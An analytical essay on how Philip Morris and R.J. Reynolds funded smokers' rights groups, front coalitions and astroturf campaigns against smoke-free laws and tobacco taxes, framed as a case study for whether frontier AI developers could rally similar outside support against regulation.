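# Tobacco companies' smokers' rights groups and accommodation campaign, and whether AI companies could raise similar support

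## Second-hand smoke and the cigarette companies' need for other voices

From the late 1970s to the early 2000s the big American cigarette companies, above all Philip Morris (the maker of Marlboro) and R.J. Reynolds (the maker of Camel), tried to keep smoking legal indoors by getting other people to argue for it. They paid for coalitions of restaurants and shops, and for smokers' rights groups, which claimed to speak for smokers against restrictions and taxes. They also promoted "accommodation" as an alternative to smoke-free laws, which ban smoking throughout a type of indoor place. Accommodation meant smoking sections, ventilation and courtesy, as each property owner chose. Artificial intelligence companies now face proposals to restrict their most advanced work, and they too have many users and business customers. The tobacco campaigns can help us judge whether anyone could organise those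 people against restrictions, partly because lawsuits later made the cigarette companies' internal documents public.

### From a private risk to a dispute about bystanders

For a long time, the argument about smoking concerned people who had chosen to smoke, and companies could answer most calls for restriction by pointing to that choice. This answer didn't work for second-hand smoke (called "environmental tobacco smoke", or ETS, in company documents), because people near a smoker, such as a waiter or a colleague at the next desk, breathe it without choosing to.

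The industry was already worried about second-hand smoke in 1978, when the Roper Organization, a polling firm, interviewed 2,511 people for the Tobacco Institute, the companies' joint lobbying body. *ROPER SURVEY 780000 HIGHLIGHTS OF THE STUDY* (1978), a set of handwritten notes on the poll kept by Tufts University, says that anti-smoking organisations had already convinced smokers that cigarettes harmed them, and expresses the fear that they would soon convince non-smokers that smoke harmed them too.

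Support for limits on smoking in public places was growing in the early 1970s, even among smokers. SourceWatch's *Public favors smoking restrictions* reproduces surveys from an industry file in which the share of smokers who wanted such limits rose from 42% in 1970 to 51% in 1975. Among people who had never smoked, it rose from 68% to 82%. So about half of the smokers the companies later hoped to speak for agreed, at least in principle, with people who wanted restrictions. But "limits" could mean a smoking section, and the Roper Organization's polling for the Institute in 1976 found growing support for that kind of separation. Accommodation therefore had broader public support than unrestricted smoking.

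In 1986 the Surgeon General, the US government's chief spokesman on public health, concluded that second-hand smoke causes disease, including lung cancer, in healthy non-smokers. The same report found that separating smokers and non-smokers within one air space may reduce exposure but does not eliminate it. This was awkward for everyone who favoured separate sections, including the government, whose health goals for 1990 called for state laws requiring separate smoking areas in workplaces and restaurants, according to CDC, the federal disease-control agency. Two years after the report, the US banned smoking on domestic flights of under two hours, and Gallup describes a "slew" of state and local restrictions over the following decade.

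The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) went further with a risk assessment that put second-hand smoke in its top category, substances known to cause cancer in humans. In April 1991, the Tobacco Institute's executive committee had approved a plan to prevent the assessment's release and to forestall federal, state and local laws, according to *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study of Secondhand Tobacco Smoke*. Related research proposals were meant to steer the federal workplace safety regulator towards a ventilation standard rather than a ban. The EPA still released its report in December 1992, according to *'To quarterback behind the scenes, third-party efforts'* (Fallin, Grana and Glantz, 2013), although company papers often date the rating to 1993. In a strategy paper from the files of a Philip Morris communications director, quoted in SourceWatch's *ETS (Environmental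 tobacco smoke) Media Strategy*, the writer forecast that the issue would extend to taxation and marketing rules, and worried most about customers being "practically deprived of more and more locations in which they can smoke".

### What workplace bans would cost in sales

That last worry was about money, and the companies had put numbers on it. Using a 1984 Roper survey, the Tobacco Institute's staff found that people who worked under smoking restrictions, most of which were light, smoked about one and a quarter fewer cigarettes a day than other workers. The staff estimated that this group represented some 15 million Americans, so the difference came to nearly 7 billion cigarettes a year.

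Philip Morris did a fuller calculation in a 1992 memo. Extracts appear in *Quotes from Internal Tobacco Industry Documents*, a collection on the state of Oklahoma's website. Smokers whose workplaces banned smoking outright consumed 11–15% less than the average smoker and quit at a rate 84% higher. The company's analysts estimated that if every workplace banned smoking outright, the industry's average consumption would fall by 8.7–10.1% from its 1991 level and the quitting rate would rise by 74%. Designated smoking areas, however, had "very little effect on consumption". The company therefore had a commercial reason to prefer smoking areas to bans, and the analysts concluded that it should go on supporting accommodation at work.

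The estimate compared smokers under a ban with smokers in general. The two groups may have differed before any ban (if one had more office workers and the other more builders, for example), so some of the gap may have had another cause. A decade later, *Effect of smoke-free workplaces on smoking behaviour* (Fichtenberg and Glantz, 2002) provided an outside check by pooling 26 studies from four countries, many of which had followed workplaces as they introduced bans. Going completely smoke-free was associated with a fall of 3.8 percentage points in the share of employees who smoked, and those who still smoked had 3.1 fewer cigarettes a day. Averaged over all employees, including non-smokers, consumption dropped by 1.3 cigarettes a day, or 29%.

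Fichtenberg and Glantz estimated that making every workplace in the United States smoke-free would cut national consumption by 4.5% and cost the industry $1.7 billion a year. This is about half of Philip Morris's figure, but it starts from a later date, when more workplaces had bans. By the late 1990s, 69% of indoor workers already had smoke-free workplaces, and the 4.5% is only what the remaining 31% would add. About half of American adults worked indoors outside the home, so a 29% drop among all of them, starting from no bans, would cut national consumption by roughly 14%. Philip Morris's figure of about 10% starts from 1991, when some bans were already in force, so the two estimates fit together reasonably well.

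The findings fit Philip Morris's view less well on smoking sections. In the three studies that allowed a comparison, complete bans had about twice the effect of partial ones, which implies that partial restrictions cut smoking by a fair amount. Philip Morris may have slightly underestimated how much accommodation would reduce smoking. But complete bans still had the larger effect, and the company based its policy on that ranking.

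### Why the companies wanted others to speak

A cigarette company could not easily tell a city council that it opposed a smoking ban because the ban would help people quit, so it needed other arguments and people whom the public would believe. Fallin and colleagues write that the industry worked through third parties because its own credibility was low, a problem company staff acknowledged among themselves. In a 1994 presentation, Tina Walls, a Philip Morris vice-president, conceded that the economic arguments against bans had no credibility with the public, since "our dire predictions in the past rarely came true". Even congressmen from tobacco-growing states were losing heart, according to a draft plan written at the company in 1993.

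The industry responded by dividing the work among several groups, each suited to a different part of the dispute. Scientists could contest the evidence on second-hand smoke, restaurant owners could talk about lost trade, and smokers could talk about rights without having a product to sell. *PUBLIC SMOKING PROGRAMS OF THE TOBACCO INSTITUTE* (1989), an outline from October of that year, shows much the same division in practice, with consulting scientists, a focus on ventilation, and approaches to both labour unions and smokers as allies. Its catalogue entry lists the sheet metal workers' union among the subjects, presumably because the union's members make ventilation ducts.

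Smokers looked like the companies' largest potential constituency, meaning a group of people or businesses with a shared stake in a policy whom politicians expect to act on it. SourceWatch's *Recruitment/use of smokers for advocacy* quotes a Philip Morris speaker who in 1985 described America's 50 million smokers as "a formidable number of voters" and guessed that those who had given up on quitting would resist higher cigarette taxes. But smokers would be a constituency only if they acted on their shared interest. SourceWatch's *Tobacco Institute Public Smoking Program State Activities Division* summarises a 1988 speech in which another speaker told the Tobacco Institute's executive committee that smokers had so far been "less than willing to stand up for themselves".

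One explanation is the free-rider problem, in which people who would gain from a group's success do not join because they gain either way. If a town drops its smoking ban, smokers who skipped the hearing can smoke in its restaurants just as freely as those who attended. But a cigarette company has enough at stake to pay for the organising by itself. The other explanation is that many smokers did not much mind the restrictions, or half welcomed them, as the 1975 survey suggests. The difference matters because a company can overcome free riding by paying someone to draft the letters and dial the numbers, but it cannot so easily make smokers resent restrictions they do not mind.

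When the industry had no suitable ally, it could create one. A front group appears independent but is created, funded or directed by a company whose interest it serves. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* (Gannon, Bach and colleagues, 2023) adds that such groups usually hide or play down the connection. As an example, the 1988 speaker told the committee that when the Massachusetts transport authority restricted smoking, the industry worked behind the scenes to set up "Commuters for Fair Treatment" to protest in the media and before the legislature.

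An astroturf campaign, named after the artificial grass, looks like spontaneous public action, but a company or its agents organise it. In 1992 Gary Auxier of the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller proposed a "New Boston Tea Party" against tobacco and other excise taxes, in which citizens would turn out with signs, lapel buttons, petitions and even costumes. People who take part in an astroturf campaign may sincerely support its cause. Fallin and colleagues note that the smokers' rights groups had grassroots members in several places, even though the cigarette companies created, coordinated and paid for the groups.

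Some allies are harder to classify, such as Citizens for a Sound Economy, a free-market think tank that David Koch of Koch Industries co-founded in 1984. It took at least $5.3 million from tobacco companies between 1991 and 2002, as well as money from oil, chemical and drug companies. In August 1992, before the EPA report came out, it sponsored a conference on over-regulation with Vice President Dan Quayle as a speaker, and Burson-Marsteller worked on the press coverage. The group probably believed what it said about regulation, which was an advantage for the industry. A former R.J. Reynolds field coordinator said of such allies that "a tax is a tax is a tax to these guys", so they could oppose a cigarette tax without defending cigarettes.

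The companies cared a great deal about where these voices were heard. In 1984 the Tobacco Institute counted more than 1,000 bills on public smoking over the previous decade and credited the industry with defeating over 90% of them. Town and city councils were harder to influence, because there were so many of them and their members lived among the non-smokers who were complaining. The companies were therefore drawn to preemption, a rule in a higher level of law that stops lower levels, such as cities or states, from passing stricter laws. SourceWatch's *Legislated smoking bans* describes how Philip Morris backed state laws that required smoking areas and barred localities from going further. The same strategy included suing one large city that had passed a ban, as a warning to the others. Even so, by August 2001, 234 American communities had ordinances that made all workplaces smoke-free.

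### What the company archives can and cannot prove

Nearly all of this comes from papers the companies never meant to publish. In the 1990s an anonymous source sent a large batch of them to Stanton Glantz, a Californian academic and anti-smoking campaigner. Lawsuits then released millions more pages, according to *Trust Us*, by the campaign group ASH. In 1998 the companies settled with 46 states. In 2006 a federal court ordered them to keep making public, for 15 years, the internal documents they produced in American smoking and health litigation, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*. By the time Fallin and colleagues searched the main online archive, it held over 80 million pages. They used a "snowball" search, taking names and dates from one document to search for the next.

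Documents like these are very good evidence of who paid, who gave instructions and what managers believed. The 1992 sales memo is persuasive because its writers had no reason to mislead their own colleagues. The documents are much weaker evidence of results, because a plan may never have been carried out and a report of success often comes from someone whose budget depends on it. When a Philip Morris executive asked in 1999 whether Citizens for a Sound Economy was worth its funding, the vice-president for federal government affairs replied that it had generated several thousand calls to Congress. Perhaps it had, but the reply does not show that the calls changed a vote. A company's file also cannot settle whether a member of a smokers' group was sincere, since the member did not write it.

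The archive is also incomplete, because it holds only what courts forced the companies to release. *Four types of killjoy*, from the IEA, a British free-market think tank, quotes the charge that the companies systematically concealed, edited and destroyed records. Most of the people who have read the documents closely are opponents of the industry. Glantz co-wrote both the workplace review and the study of third-party groups, and an anti-smoking foundation paid for SourceWatch's tobacco pages. Readers can check the quotations against the originals, but these opponents largely chose which ones to publish.

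### Restrictions on frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. Some proposals would require developers, for example, to assess a model's dangers and guard against them. Others would require testing by outsiders. The most far-reaching would limit or forbid the building of stronger systems, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill of September 2026, would do. Developers have an obvious interest in opposing at least some of these proposals, and like the cigarette companies, they might prefer that others argue against them. A smoke-free law stopped smokers from smoking in a restaurant, while a limit on frontier AI would probably mean that people who rely on a chatbot get a better product late or never. Who besides the developers would bother to oppose such a limit, and would they do so without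 being asked?

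## R.J. Reynolds and its local smokers' rights groups

R.J. Reynolds began organising smokers in 1986. That November Thomas Ogburn, the company's director of public issues, sent the chief executive a memo on what he called the "Partisan Project". SourceWatch's *Partisan Project* quotes Ogburn's complaint that "anti-smoking extremists" were dominating the media and gradually taking over the legislative process. Hardly anyone was objecting in public, which he thought had created a perception that smokers "don't care about their rights". The project was meant "to correct this misconception".

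Ogburn assumed that smokers minded the restrictions and only needed organising. Over the next few years, the company tested that assumption fairly thoroughly.

### From a cigarette coupon to a monthly meeting

Reynolds began by searching its marketing database of millions of smokers for people who agreed with the company on at least one of its main issues. A smoker who disliked cigarette taxes but accepted smoking sections could still be useful. Staff then contacted these people, gave them arguments and media training, and suggested ways to object.

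*The Tobacco Industry's Smoke Screen*, a hostile opinion article in the Christian Science Monitor from August 1989, reports that Reynolds then compiled a list of smokers in Springfield, Illinois, sent them invitations and rented a hotel room, where it provided speakers, soda, cookies, lighters and ashtrays. The company took names for such meetings from cigarette rebate coupons and similar promotions. It did not advertise the meetings because it wanted to avoid confrontations with local health groups.

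The audience watched a scripted programme and a videotape that portrayed smokers as a persecuted minority. Speakers talked about tobacco tax revenue and the economic importance of smokers, and urged people to oppose restrictions. Nobody mentioned the health effects of smoking or the rights of non-smokers. At the end, people signed up for a monthly meeting, which established a smokers' rights group in the town. Reynolds was working on 239 such first meetings across the country.

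Smokers could also call a free telephone line. Hughes, the company's coordinator in South Carolina, explained in *1991 South Carolina Plan* (1991) that every caller in the state got a letter and an information packet. If there was a group nearby, the letter directed the caller to it, and the group's leader got a copy and was encouraged to contact the caller. If there was no group nearby, the letter invited the caller to start one. Anyone who replied got an immediate call to judge their "interest, ability and energy", then a start-up package, then another call two or three weeks later.

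A field coordinator kept each group going after it formed. According to Fallin and colleagues, the coordinators supplied nearly everything members might otherwise have had to write, including meeting agendas, petitions, letters to newspapers and politicians, and a script for phoning officials. Hughes planned to call every group leader just before the monthly meeting to go over the topics, and just afterwards to hear how it went. Members also received *Choice*, the company's free newsletter.

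This was a sensible response to the free-rider problem, since smokers could take part with just a signature, a phone call or an evening a month. Reynolds still needed local people who would keep at it, and there were few of them. Hughes had four leaders keen enough to travel around the state helping other smokers start groups, which she called a "Discipleship Program". She thought recruits would be impressed to meet a committed smoker who was "not RJR paid", although her own expense account would cover the leaders' mileage, meals and lodging.

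### The claim of 550 groups

SourceWatch's *Building a Public Constituency* quotes a 37-page strategy document in which Reynolds hoped "to foster the largest, most vocal constituency of individuals in America". The company wanted a smokers' rights group in every metropolitan area of more than 25,000 people. The document's writer expected that by the end of the year there would be 550 groups in 500 of the country's 750 such areas, covering all 50 states, and another 50 groups in smaller places.

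The archive's catalogue dates this document to 1987, which is almost certainly too early. Reynolds was still holding its 239 first meetings in August 1989, and the earliest clear date for a first meeting in South Carolina is October of that year. The writer also said that the groups "vary in age, size and quality" and that some had already combined, which would be odd so soon after Ogburn's memo.

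The company's count seems to fit the end of 1990 best. By then Hughes had groups in six of the ten South Carolina areas on her map, close to the national figure of two-thirds, and her first objective for 1991 was to hold meetings in the remaining cities of 25,000. If that date is right, Reynolds took about four years to build the network, and many of the groups were very new at the time of the count. Four of the six in South Carolina had formed or re-formed since July 1990.

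### Seventy-six active members in South Carolina

Reynolds counted groups, which could be very small. Hughes attached a census to her plan, with the number of active members and "associates" in each place, and gave her opinion of each group.

| Group | Active members | Associates | Hughes's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia | 8 | 22 | Mediocre |
| Greenville | 15 | 30 | Strong, very energetic |
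| Spartanburg | 8 | 20 | Strong and dependable |
| Florence | 20 | 35 | Once strong, now weak |
| Anderson | 15 | 40 | Strong, very energetic |
| Charleston | 10 | 10 | New, with three dependable leaders |
| Total | 76 | 157 | |

Reynolds said in its 1994 advertising that there were 45 million American smokers. South Carolina had about 1.4% of the American population, which suggests it had roughly 630,000 smokers. About one in 8,000 of them was an active member, or one in 2,700 counting associates. Hughes had no reason to undercount, and recruiting should have been easier in South Carolina than in most places because it was one of the main tobacco-growing states. If groups elsewhere were about the same size, 600 of them would have had fewer than 8,000 active members in total.

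These few people still got surprising access to politicians. Five of the six groups, with 66 active members between them, had delivered petitions and met a US senator or representative. The sixth, Charleston, had only formed that autumn. A member of Congress who meets a delegation of constituents probably does not work out what fraction of local smokers it represents, and Hughes understood this. She listed each group alongside the state legislators for its area, so her census also recorded which legislators the groups could reach.

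Politics also affected where Hughes organised next. Beaufort was well below the 25,000 threshold, although she got to over 100,000 by adding Hilton Head and the surrounding counties. Its state senator chaired the finance committee, and she expected an attempt to raise the cigarette tax. He was a smoker and already friendly to tobacco, but he had narrowly won his last two elections and had since become more responsive to constituents. Hughes thought a local group would "help maintain his resolve". Ten or fifteen people could realistically do this, because they could give a sympathetic politician some political cover without swinging many votes.

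Hughes also wanted members to report any local business that was considering smoking restrictions, and to volunteer for the committees that would write their own employers' smoking policies. One smoker could have real influence on a small committee, and the companies' own estimates suggested that workplace rules had a large effect on sales.

The groups had a core of committed members. In January 1991, 39 people from seven groups attended a Saturday training seminar in Columbia on dealing with the media, second-hand smoke, workplace rules and coalition-building. That is equivalent to half of the active membership in the census, a high turnout for a voluntary organisation. Florence, in the tobacco-growing part of the state, had the most active members, but Hughes rated it as weak because of a "negative interaction" with Reynolds staff stemming from a tobacco festival.

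### Members who came to complain

Coordinators elsewhere had a harder time. SourceWatch's *R.J. Reynolds Partisan Movement Weekly Activity Report* quotes a field coordinator in the south-west who wrote to the company in November 1990. One group leader was growing frustrated with members who wanted to "gripe but do nothing about it". Another had resigned, fed up with people who, the coordinator wrote, came to sit around and get drunk. A third group drew 20 people to every monthly meeting but could not get any of them to take on a task. The coordinator could think of five people around Flagstaff, Arizona, who might help.

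These members resented the restrictions but left the work to others, as the free-rider explanation predicts. Indifference may better explain the far larger number who never came. The Christian Science Monitor article cites evidence that a strong majority of smoking passengers supported the ban on smoking during short domestic flights, which the industry-backed Smokers' Rights Alliance was asking Congress to drop.

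The same coordinator also reported some successes. One group had raised $100 with a "Smokers Rights Ball", and another had held a "Great American Smoke-In". More usefully for the company, two groups had persuaded local hospitals, one of them for veterans, to bring back smoking rooms on the ground floor, and were now pressing for rooms on the other floors. Hospital managers could provide these rooms fairly cheaply, and the people asking for them presumably used the buildings. A request for a room was also much easier to defend than a demand for unrestricted smoking.

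### Whether the groups stopped local laws

Fallin and colleagues conclude that the smokers' rights groups were "ineffectual", particularly at stopping local smoke-free laws, and that the companies phased them out in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Mother Jones' *Tobacco Strikes Back* (1996) had already described the movement as "less-than-effective". Both sources oppose the industry, and opponents have some incentive to make a front group sound powerful, so their low opinion of these groups is fairly credible. But the Christian Science Monitor article, which is just as hostile, says the groups did generate resistance to local health measures in a few places.

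In Arlington, Texas, the city council was considering restricting smoking in workplaces and public places and requiring separate ventilation in restaurants. Ogburn (1991) told a colleague in *Public Issues Weekly Update* that Reynolds staff telephoned smokers on the weekend before the vote and asked them to call the council. Staff wanted each of the nine members to receive 15 calls. They gave priority to the three who were undecided, then the three who opposed the ordinance, and lastly the three who seemed to support it. The council rejected the measure by 7 votes to 2, and members mentioned the calls in their discussion. If Ogburn's count of the members' positions was right, at least four of the six who had been undecided or in favour voted no, after a campaign of at most about 135 planned calls.

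Ogburn was reporting the week's highlights, so he was unlikely to dwell on failures. The calls may not have decided the vote, since restaurant owners facing the cost of a new ventilation system also had good reason to lobby. Still, it's quite plausible that 15 calls in a weekend would impress someone who seldom hears from the public about an ordinance.

It is less clear that the smokers' rights *groups* deserve the credit. Ogburn wrote only that his staff had called smokers, and they could have found the numbers in the marketing database rather than through the groups. In the same week, he was preparing to call about 12,000 "activists" in New Jersey to ask them to support a bill protecting smokers' jobs, which the governor had vetoed. Hughes's six groups had only 233 names between them. Responding to a call also took much less effort than taking part in a group. Readers of *Choice* were also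 willing to do small things. By the end of January, the newsletter had apparently brought in over 28,000 requests for a brochure on youth smoking, compared with 2,500 from the Tobacco Institute's media advertising.

Much of Ogburn's update concerned taxes. He was organising calls and letters against increases of 30 cents a pack in Pennsylvania, 25 in Montana and 10 in Iowa, and preparing for another in Minnesota. A tax was probably a better issue to campaign on than a smoking ban. It cost every smoker money, including those happy to sit in a smoking section, and non-smokers could oppose it on principle. Montana's voters had rejected a similar increase by 59% to 41% the previous November, and many of them must have been non-smokers.

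People whose living depended on tobacco were even more useful. In Virginia, tobacco growers and the board of Halifax County worked to defeat a bill that would have let counties tax cigarettes. Reynolds had helped by mobilising tobacco market leaders the previous autumn. Afterwards the chairperson of the counties' association apologised to Halifax and promised to leave tobacco out of the next year's request, a result that no smokers' group in these papers matched.

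The groups had little to do with the legal fight over local rules, as South Carolina shows. In 1990 the state passed a law that restricted smoking in public buildings but allowed designated smoking areas, with a maximum fine of $25. Hughes called it "the best proactive legislation in the nation". Oconee County and the town of Goose Creek passed stricter ordinances anyway. Goose Creek was in the Charleston group's area, but the group may have formed too late to oppose the ordinance. To defeat both ordinances, the industry's lobbyists were relying instead on the state attorney general, who they expected to rule that state law preempted local law.

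Fallin and colleagues' verdict seems right about the groups as lasting organisations, but it is probably too harsh if it also covers the telephone campaigns. A test would compare towns that had a group with similar towns that didn't. Without that test, the groups may have delayed some ordinances by a year or two, which would have helped Reynolds somewhat.

### Freedom, choice and privacy

Some people at Reynolds were already looking for support beyond smokers. In November 1990, two weeks before the gloomy report from the south-west, Tim Hyde, the director of national field operations, wrote a memo, quoted by Fallin and colleagues, proposing "broad coalitions around the issue-cluster of freedom, choice and privacy". Hyde wanted to combine local organising with intellectual work, based in Washington and New York, that would supply the theory. He called the result a "movement" that would change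 how people thought about the role of government and big business in their lives.

Coalitions with opponents of taxes and regulation got around the main weakness of the Partisan Project, which was that smokers were a minority, many of them accepted restrictions, and few would do any work. These opponents were more numerous and already had organisations with staff, members and donors. Reynolds did not need to persuade them to care about smoking. A former field coordinator recalled that the emphasis on coalitions came in about the third year of the groups, and that anti-tax organisations were "a natural".

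The smokers' groups continued, but Reynolds now worked with them through another firm. In 1993, the year Philip Morris set up its own National Smokers Alliance, a public relations firm called Ramhurst opened with Reynolds's support, led by two of the company's former coordinators, James Ellis and Doug Goodyear. By 1994 Ramhurst was providing the groups' field staff. One of its campaigns in New Jersey shows how the groups' role had shrunk. When the state considered a tobacco tax increase in 1996, a Ramhurst representative recruited allies to write newspaper opinion articles against it. These included the president of the state's smokers' rights group, Grover Norquist of Americans for Tax Reform, and the state president of Citizens for a Sound Economy, a free-market think tank.

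Most of the $5.3 million that Citizens for a Sound Economy received in tobacco money came from Philip Morris, which gave the think tank $250,000 a year in the early 1990s to start six state chapters. The Tobacco Institute gave the New Jersey chapter $40,000 for the tax fight there. The chapter's campaign used mailings, radio advertisements and "patch-through" calls, in which a caller phones a voter and connects them directly to a politician's office.

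Philip Morris paid another $400,000 for a campaign against President Clinton's health care plan of 1993–94, which would have added 75 cents to the tax on a pack of cigarettes. SourceWatch's *Philip Morris's role in defeating Clinton's health care proposal* quotes a company memo on what the money paid for in the districts of one important House committee's members, including town hall meetings, direct mail, polling and visits to newspaper editors. The memo's summary of the campaign's message covers government-run health care, job losses, rationing and bureaucracy, but does not mention cigarettes.

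It's unclear what the companies got for their money. Clinton's plan failed, but most scholars who have studied its defeat give the tobacco industry little or no credit. In 1999 Citizens for a Sound Economy campaigned against a federal lawsuit over smoking-related health costs, in the name of 250,000 "grassroots members". Congress refused the Justice Department's request for funds, but other departments then paid and the government sued anyway.

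The supporters of these organisations did not necessarily want what the tobacco companies wanted. Citizens for a Sound Economy split in 2004 into Americans for Prosperity and FreedomWorks, which helped to organise the Tea Party, an anti-tax movement prominent from 2009. Both successors campaigned against smoke-free laws. Yet Fallin and colleagues cite a 2011 survey which found that, in states without such a law, 72% of people who identified with the Tea Party favoured one, compared with 75% of its opponents.

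### Get Government Off Our Back

Reynolds took Hyde's approach furthest in 1994, when it faced two federal threats. In February, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it intended to regulate tobacco as a drug. In April, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed regulating indoor air in workplaces that allowed smoking. *The Creation of Industry Front Groups* (Apollonio and Bero, 2007) reconstructs the company's response from about 200 documents, mostly from company files.

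The Get Government Off Our Back coalition seems to have begun with a Reynolds advertisement. In June 1994 the company published a picture of a man in front of a pickup truck, who described himself as one of 45 million smokers and said he would like to get the government off his back. The text warned that after cigarettes the government would come for "liquor and fast food and buttermilk". In October Mongoven, Biscoe and Duchin, a public relations firm working for Reynolds, proposed the coalition.

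The coalition's first members came from North Carolina and included tobacco growers, warehouses and wholesalers. By early 1995 those names had gone from the membership list, which now had 39 national organisations, including the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Rifle Association and a legal association for home-schooling families. Apollonio and Bero found that at least 18 of the 39 had received tobacco money and that another three had grown out of groups that had. The other 18 had no known financial link to the industry. Many members already opposed regulation for their own reasons, and some were important organisations in their own right. But the coalition itself was artificial, since Reynolds paid for it through the public relations firm and Reynolds's name appeared nowhere.

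The organisers were careful not to mention tobacco. In the coalition's literature, they said that civic groups "have already been forming all over the country" in response to government waste. They also claimed to be protecting small businesses from larger firms, which often welcomed regulation because it wiped out their smaller competitors. In Florida, Reynolds recruited a state senator to speak at a rally with "no mention of tobacco" in the discussion. In other states, its lobbyists could approach legislators who might not realise who they were dealing with. By August 1995, people from the member organisations were signing newspaper articles that Reynolds had written.

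Get Government Off Our Back hid the industry's role much better than the smokers' rights groups had. Journalists and researchers quickly exposed the industry funding of those groups, but Apollonio and Bero found only one earlier publication that identified Get Government Off Our Back as an industry front, an academic paper from 2002. By then the coalition had been inactive for about six years.

It is unclear how much the coalition affected policy. Apollonio and Bero call it "an unqualified success" that helped to derail both federal proposals. In March 1995 it held rallies in 12 states, and several state legislators signed its resolution for a halt to new regulation. The US House of Representatives passed a freeze on federal rules that matched the resolution almost word for word, but it did so in February, before the rallies. The freeze was part of a programme that Republicans already had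 when they won control of Congress the previous November. Apollonio and Bero found no evidence of whether the match was deliberate. The coalition may simply have supported a change that Congress was already making.

The companies' lawyers defeated the FDA's attempt through a lawsuit, in which the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the agency had no authority over tobacco. The coalition is more likely to have influenced OSHA's workplace rule, because the agency never finished it. OSHA's hearings opened in September 1994 and drew more than 115,000 comments, most of which the tobacco industry had solicited. The comment period closed in January 1996, and OSHA withdrew the rule in December 2001.

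The comments may well have slowed the agency down. But they came from the industry's wider campaign, which began before the coalition existed, and Reynolds had stopped mentioning the coalition in its planning documents by the start of 1996, almost six years before the withdrawal. Apollonio and Bero concede that company files and press reports leave the coalition's influence uncertain. They argue that Reynolds would not have spent so much on something worthless. This is weak evidence, because Reynolds had also paid for some 600 smokers' groups.

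Even the defeat of the OSHA rule, which spared the companies a national standard, was only a partial victory because towns and cities could still pass their own laws.

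## Philip Morris and the National Smokers Alliance

In 1993, seven years after Reynolds began organising smokers, Philip Morris set up and paid for the National Smokers Alliance, a single national organisation that smokers could join in a minute or two at a bar. Reynolds, by contrast, had built hundreds of small local groups, each of which needed regular calls from a coordinator. In the July 1993 draft plan, quoted by Fallin and colleagues, the writer complained that the industry's power had "not been fully brought to bear" in support of smokers' rights.

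Burson-Marsteller, the public relations firm behind the "New Boston Tea Party" proposal, created the alliance for Philip Morris through a grassroots lobbying unit it had opened in 1992, according to TobaccoTactics' *Astroturfing*. The firm also supplied the leaders. Thomas Humber, a senior vice-president who had handled the Philip Morris account, became the alliance's president. Before joining the firm, he had been director of government affairs at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson. Gary Auxier, who had also worked on the Philip Morris account, became vice-president.

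Tobias (2000), in *Those Lovable Tobacco Execs*, quotes the anti-smoking campaigner Joe Cherner, who says the board consisted of Burson-Marsteller employees and two lawyers from Philip Morris's law firm in Virginia. This may describe the earliest board, because SourceWatch's *National Smokers Alliance* gives a more varied list for 1994–95. Humber and a former lobbyist from a Burson-Marsteller subsidiary sat with a former co-chair of the Republican National Committee, a former Treasury official and the head of a Virginia broadcasting company. The advisers included several Democrats, among them Pierre Salinger, President Kennedy's former press secretary, who was by then a Burson-Marsteller executive. These people could give the group access to politicians in both parties. Neither list includes anyone described simply as a smoker.

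The alliance at first kept its funders' names off its materials. A Tobacco Institute spokeswoman had raised the problem with industry funding in 1990, when she asked whether smokers' groups that took it would not "be viewed as an arm of the tobacco industry". But in May 1994 a National Journal reporter wrote that the alliance increasingly looked like a subsidiary of Burson-Marsteller. By the end of 1998 the alliance was openly acknowledging contributions from Philip Morris, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard, which it said the companies gave "on behalf of their consumers".

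### Recruiters in bars and bowling alleys

John Stauber, a critic of the public relations industry, wrote in a 1994 article reproduced on SourceWatch that the alliance paid hundreds of young people, mostly unemployed college students, to sign up smokers in bars and bowling alleys in Washington, Atlanta, Chicago, New York, Seattle and other cities. Eric Schippers, who ran the membership drive, said that 180 recruiters in Chicago had enlisted more than 40,000 members in the first two months. That is about 220 members per recruiter, or five per working day, which is believable if joining took only a signature.

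Burson-Marsteller also tried recruiting outside buildings. SourceWatch's *Additional Items for Discussion* quotes a March 1994 outline in which the firm reported that a small test had "yielded 6,800 members with unbelievable response". The firm wanted to do more in Baltimore, Washington and Virginia, perhaps with a van. The location made sense because a workplace ban sends smokers outside several times a day, where a recruiter can find a number of them together, probably somewhat annoyed by the ban.

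The Alliance recruited other members through full-page newspaper advertisements with a toll-free telephone number. Callers received three free months of the newsletter, *The NSA Voice*, and ten cards for recruiting friends. A member who signed up ten people at $10 each could win a T-shirt. Callers also got stickers reading "I am a smoker and have spent $_____ in your establishment" to leave in shops and restaurants.

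Restaurant owners heard from customers who complained about smoke but didn't know how much of their revenue came from smokers, which was a problem for the tobacco industry. Stickers with dollar amounts would give owners a figure for that revenue, but would not show how many of those smokers would keep coming after a ban, or how many non-smokers were staying away because of the smoke.

### Three million members and $74,000 in dues

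By the middle of 1994 the alliance claimed more than 300,000 members. In a December 1998 press release, carried by Hotel Online's *California Bar Smoking Ban One Year Later* (1998), it claimed more than 3 million, and its closing statement repeated that figure (National Smokers Alliance, 2001). If the claim were true, about one in 17 American smokers would have belonged.

Neither of the two later statements explains what made someone a member, but most members cannot have paid dues. According to Cherner, the alliance's tax returns show only $74,000 in dues, compared with $42 million in contributions from Philip Morris between 1993 and 1996. At $10 a year, $74,000 would cover at most 7,400 members, or about one in 400 of the 3 million. Cherner doesn't make clear whether the dues figure covers one year or all four. If it covers all four, the alliance averaged fewer than 2,000 paying members.

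If the 40,000 people recruited in the Chicago drive had each paid $10, the alliance would have collected $400,000 in that city alone, more than five times the dues Cherner found. Nearly all of them must therefore have joined free. The alliance seems to have counted as a member anyone who gave their name to a recruiter or telephone operator, and it's unclear whether it ever removed people who lost interest or quit smoking.

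Dues were between 0.2% and 0.7% of what Philip Morris gave, depending on the period. Cherner was an opponent and his figures are second-hand, but Fallin and colleagues also found that Philip Morris provided almost all the money. Its exact share depends on how much came from Brown & Williamson, Lorillard and the "hundreds" of other businesses the alliance mentioned. Humber's salary was $450,000 in 1996, about six times the dues.

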